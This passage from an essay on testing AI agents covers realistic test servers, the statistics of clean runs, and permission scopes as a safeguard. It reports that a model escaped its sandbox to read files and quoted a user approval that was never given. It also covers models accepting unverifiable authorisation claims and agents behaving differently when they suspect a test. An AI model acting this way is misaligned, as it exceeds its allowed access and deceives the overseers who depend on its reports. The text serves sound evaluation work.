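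Because it is difficult to make a simulated machine look real, testers could use a real one. They could rent an ordinary server, give it a genuine certificate and an old domain name, and connect the test environment only to that server. An agent that called the server simulated would be wrong, and an attack on it would harm only the testers. People could also write the messages that the test presents as human-written. This setup would remove the most obvious clues that the agent is being tested, though attacking a server the testers control still isn't the same as attacking a stranger's.

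### How many clean runs are enough

If an agent has a probability p of acting wrongfully in each run, its chance of getting through n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of p that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. The highest value they can't rule out is approximately

> p = 3 ÷ n

After 150 clean runs, the true failure rate could therefore still be about 2%. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs, as with the earlier example of an agent that claims to be 99.9% sure. If one run fails, supporting the same claim takes about 4,700 runs in total. If all 3,600 planned runs were clean, they would support the claim for the average across those combinations, but the rate for any single combination could still be about 2%.

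A small test can easily miss a rare failure. An outside partner found that Fable 5.1 had exploited a flaw to read files outside its sandbox in one of thousands of trials. Anthropic rates the incident as low in severity. If the true rate was 1 in 3,000, a test of 150 runs would have about a 5% chance of catching the failure.

Small tests are also poor at comparing versions of a model. If a change in training doubled the rate of wrongful action from 2% to 4%, testers would need about 1,100 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With fewer runs, they are more likely to mistake a real regression for ordinary variation, which may have happened with the two versions of Mythos 5.

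The formula assumes that the runs are independent, but runs of the same scenario tend to go the same way. Sixty clean runs would normally put the limit at about 5%. If those were 12 scenarios run five times each, and all five runs of a scenario always had the same outcome, the limit would be about 22%. Testers should therefore put most of their effort into writing different scenarios instead of repeating a few.

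The runs in Anthropic's four incidents took between 10 and 34 hours, so 3,000 runs of that length would take 30,000 to 102,000 hours of agent time. With 300 running at once, they would finish in about four days to two weeks. A developer can do this before a major release, but perhaps not after every small change to the model.

Testers can learn more from each run by concentrating on difficult situations. Suppose one real task in 1,000 becomes impossible to complete within scope but could still be completed by going outside it, and testing shows that the agent acts wrongfully in at most 2% of such cases. Wrongful actions from this cause would then occur in at most 1 in 50,000 tasks. The weak point of this estimate is the frequency of such situations in real use. Anthropic says it doesn't know how often the conditions in its replication tests arise there.

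### Permission in place of belief

*Claude's Constitution* asks the model to behave consistently whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. Evaluators also need the agent they are testing to attack practice targets, because they will underestimate its ability if it holds back.

Explicit authorisation can make an agent's behaviour depend on the scope it is given, whatever it believes about the test. Evaluators can then measure its full ability by listing the practice targets and its restraint by leaving other machines off the list, without having to deceive it about where it is.

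Training agents to rely on permission will become more useful as practice networks get more realistic. UK AISI says that undefended networks will soon be too easy to reveal differences between the best models, and it plans to add active monitoring and real-time response to attacks. Such networks will look more like real companies, so an agent that attacks only what looks fake would underperform in these tests, unlike one that relies on permission.

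The main objection is that criminals can write scope statements too, so a model trained to attack whatever a prompt calls authorised would be easier to misuse. The concern is justified, since Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is more likely than Opus 5, and about as likely as Mythos 5, to accept claims of authorisation that it can't verify.

An agent may invent the permission it needs. In one case that Anthropic's monitoring caught, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and Fable 5.1 quoted an approval the user had never written. Such cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs. Still, the record of permission should be somewhere the agent can read but not write.

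Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that organisations can apply through a verification programme for the version with fewer cybersecurity restrictions. But verifying who a customer is doesn't establish which systems that customer may attack. A testing organisation could also register its permitted targets with the developer, whose software would reject any scope that included other systems. The ordinary filters would remain in place for everyone else.

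Models could also learn to treat a scope statement as a sign of a security test, and ignore the limits of tasks that come without one. Developers should therefore include scope statements in training for everyday work, such as managing email or cleaning up a database. They should also leave the statement out of some of those tasks and reward the agent for asking before it takes a consequential action.
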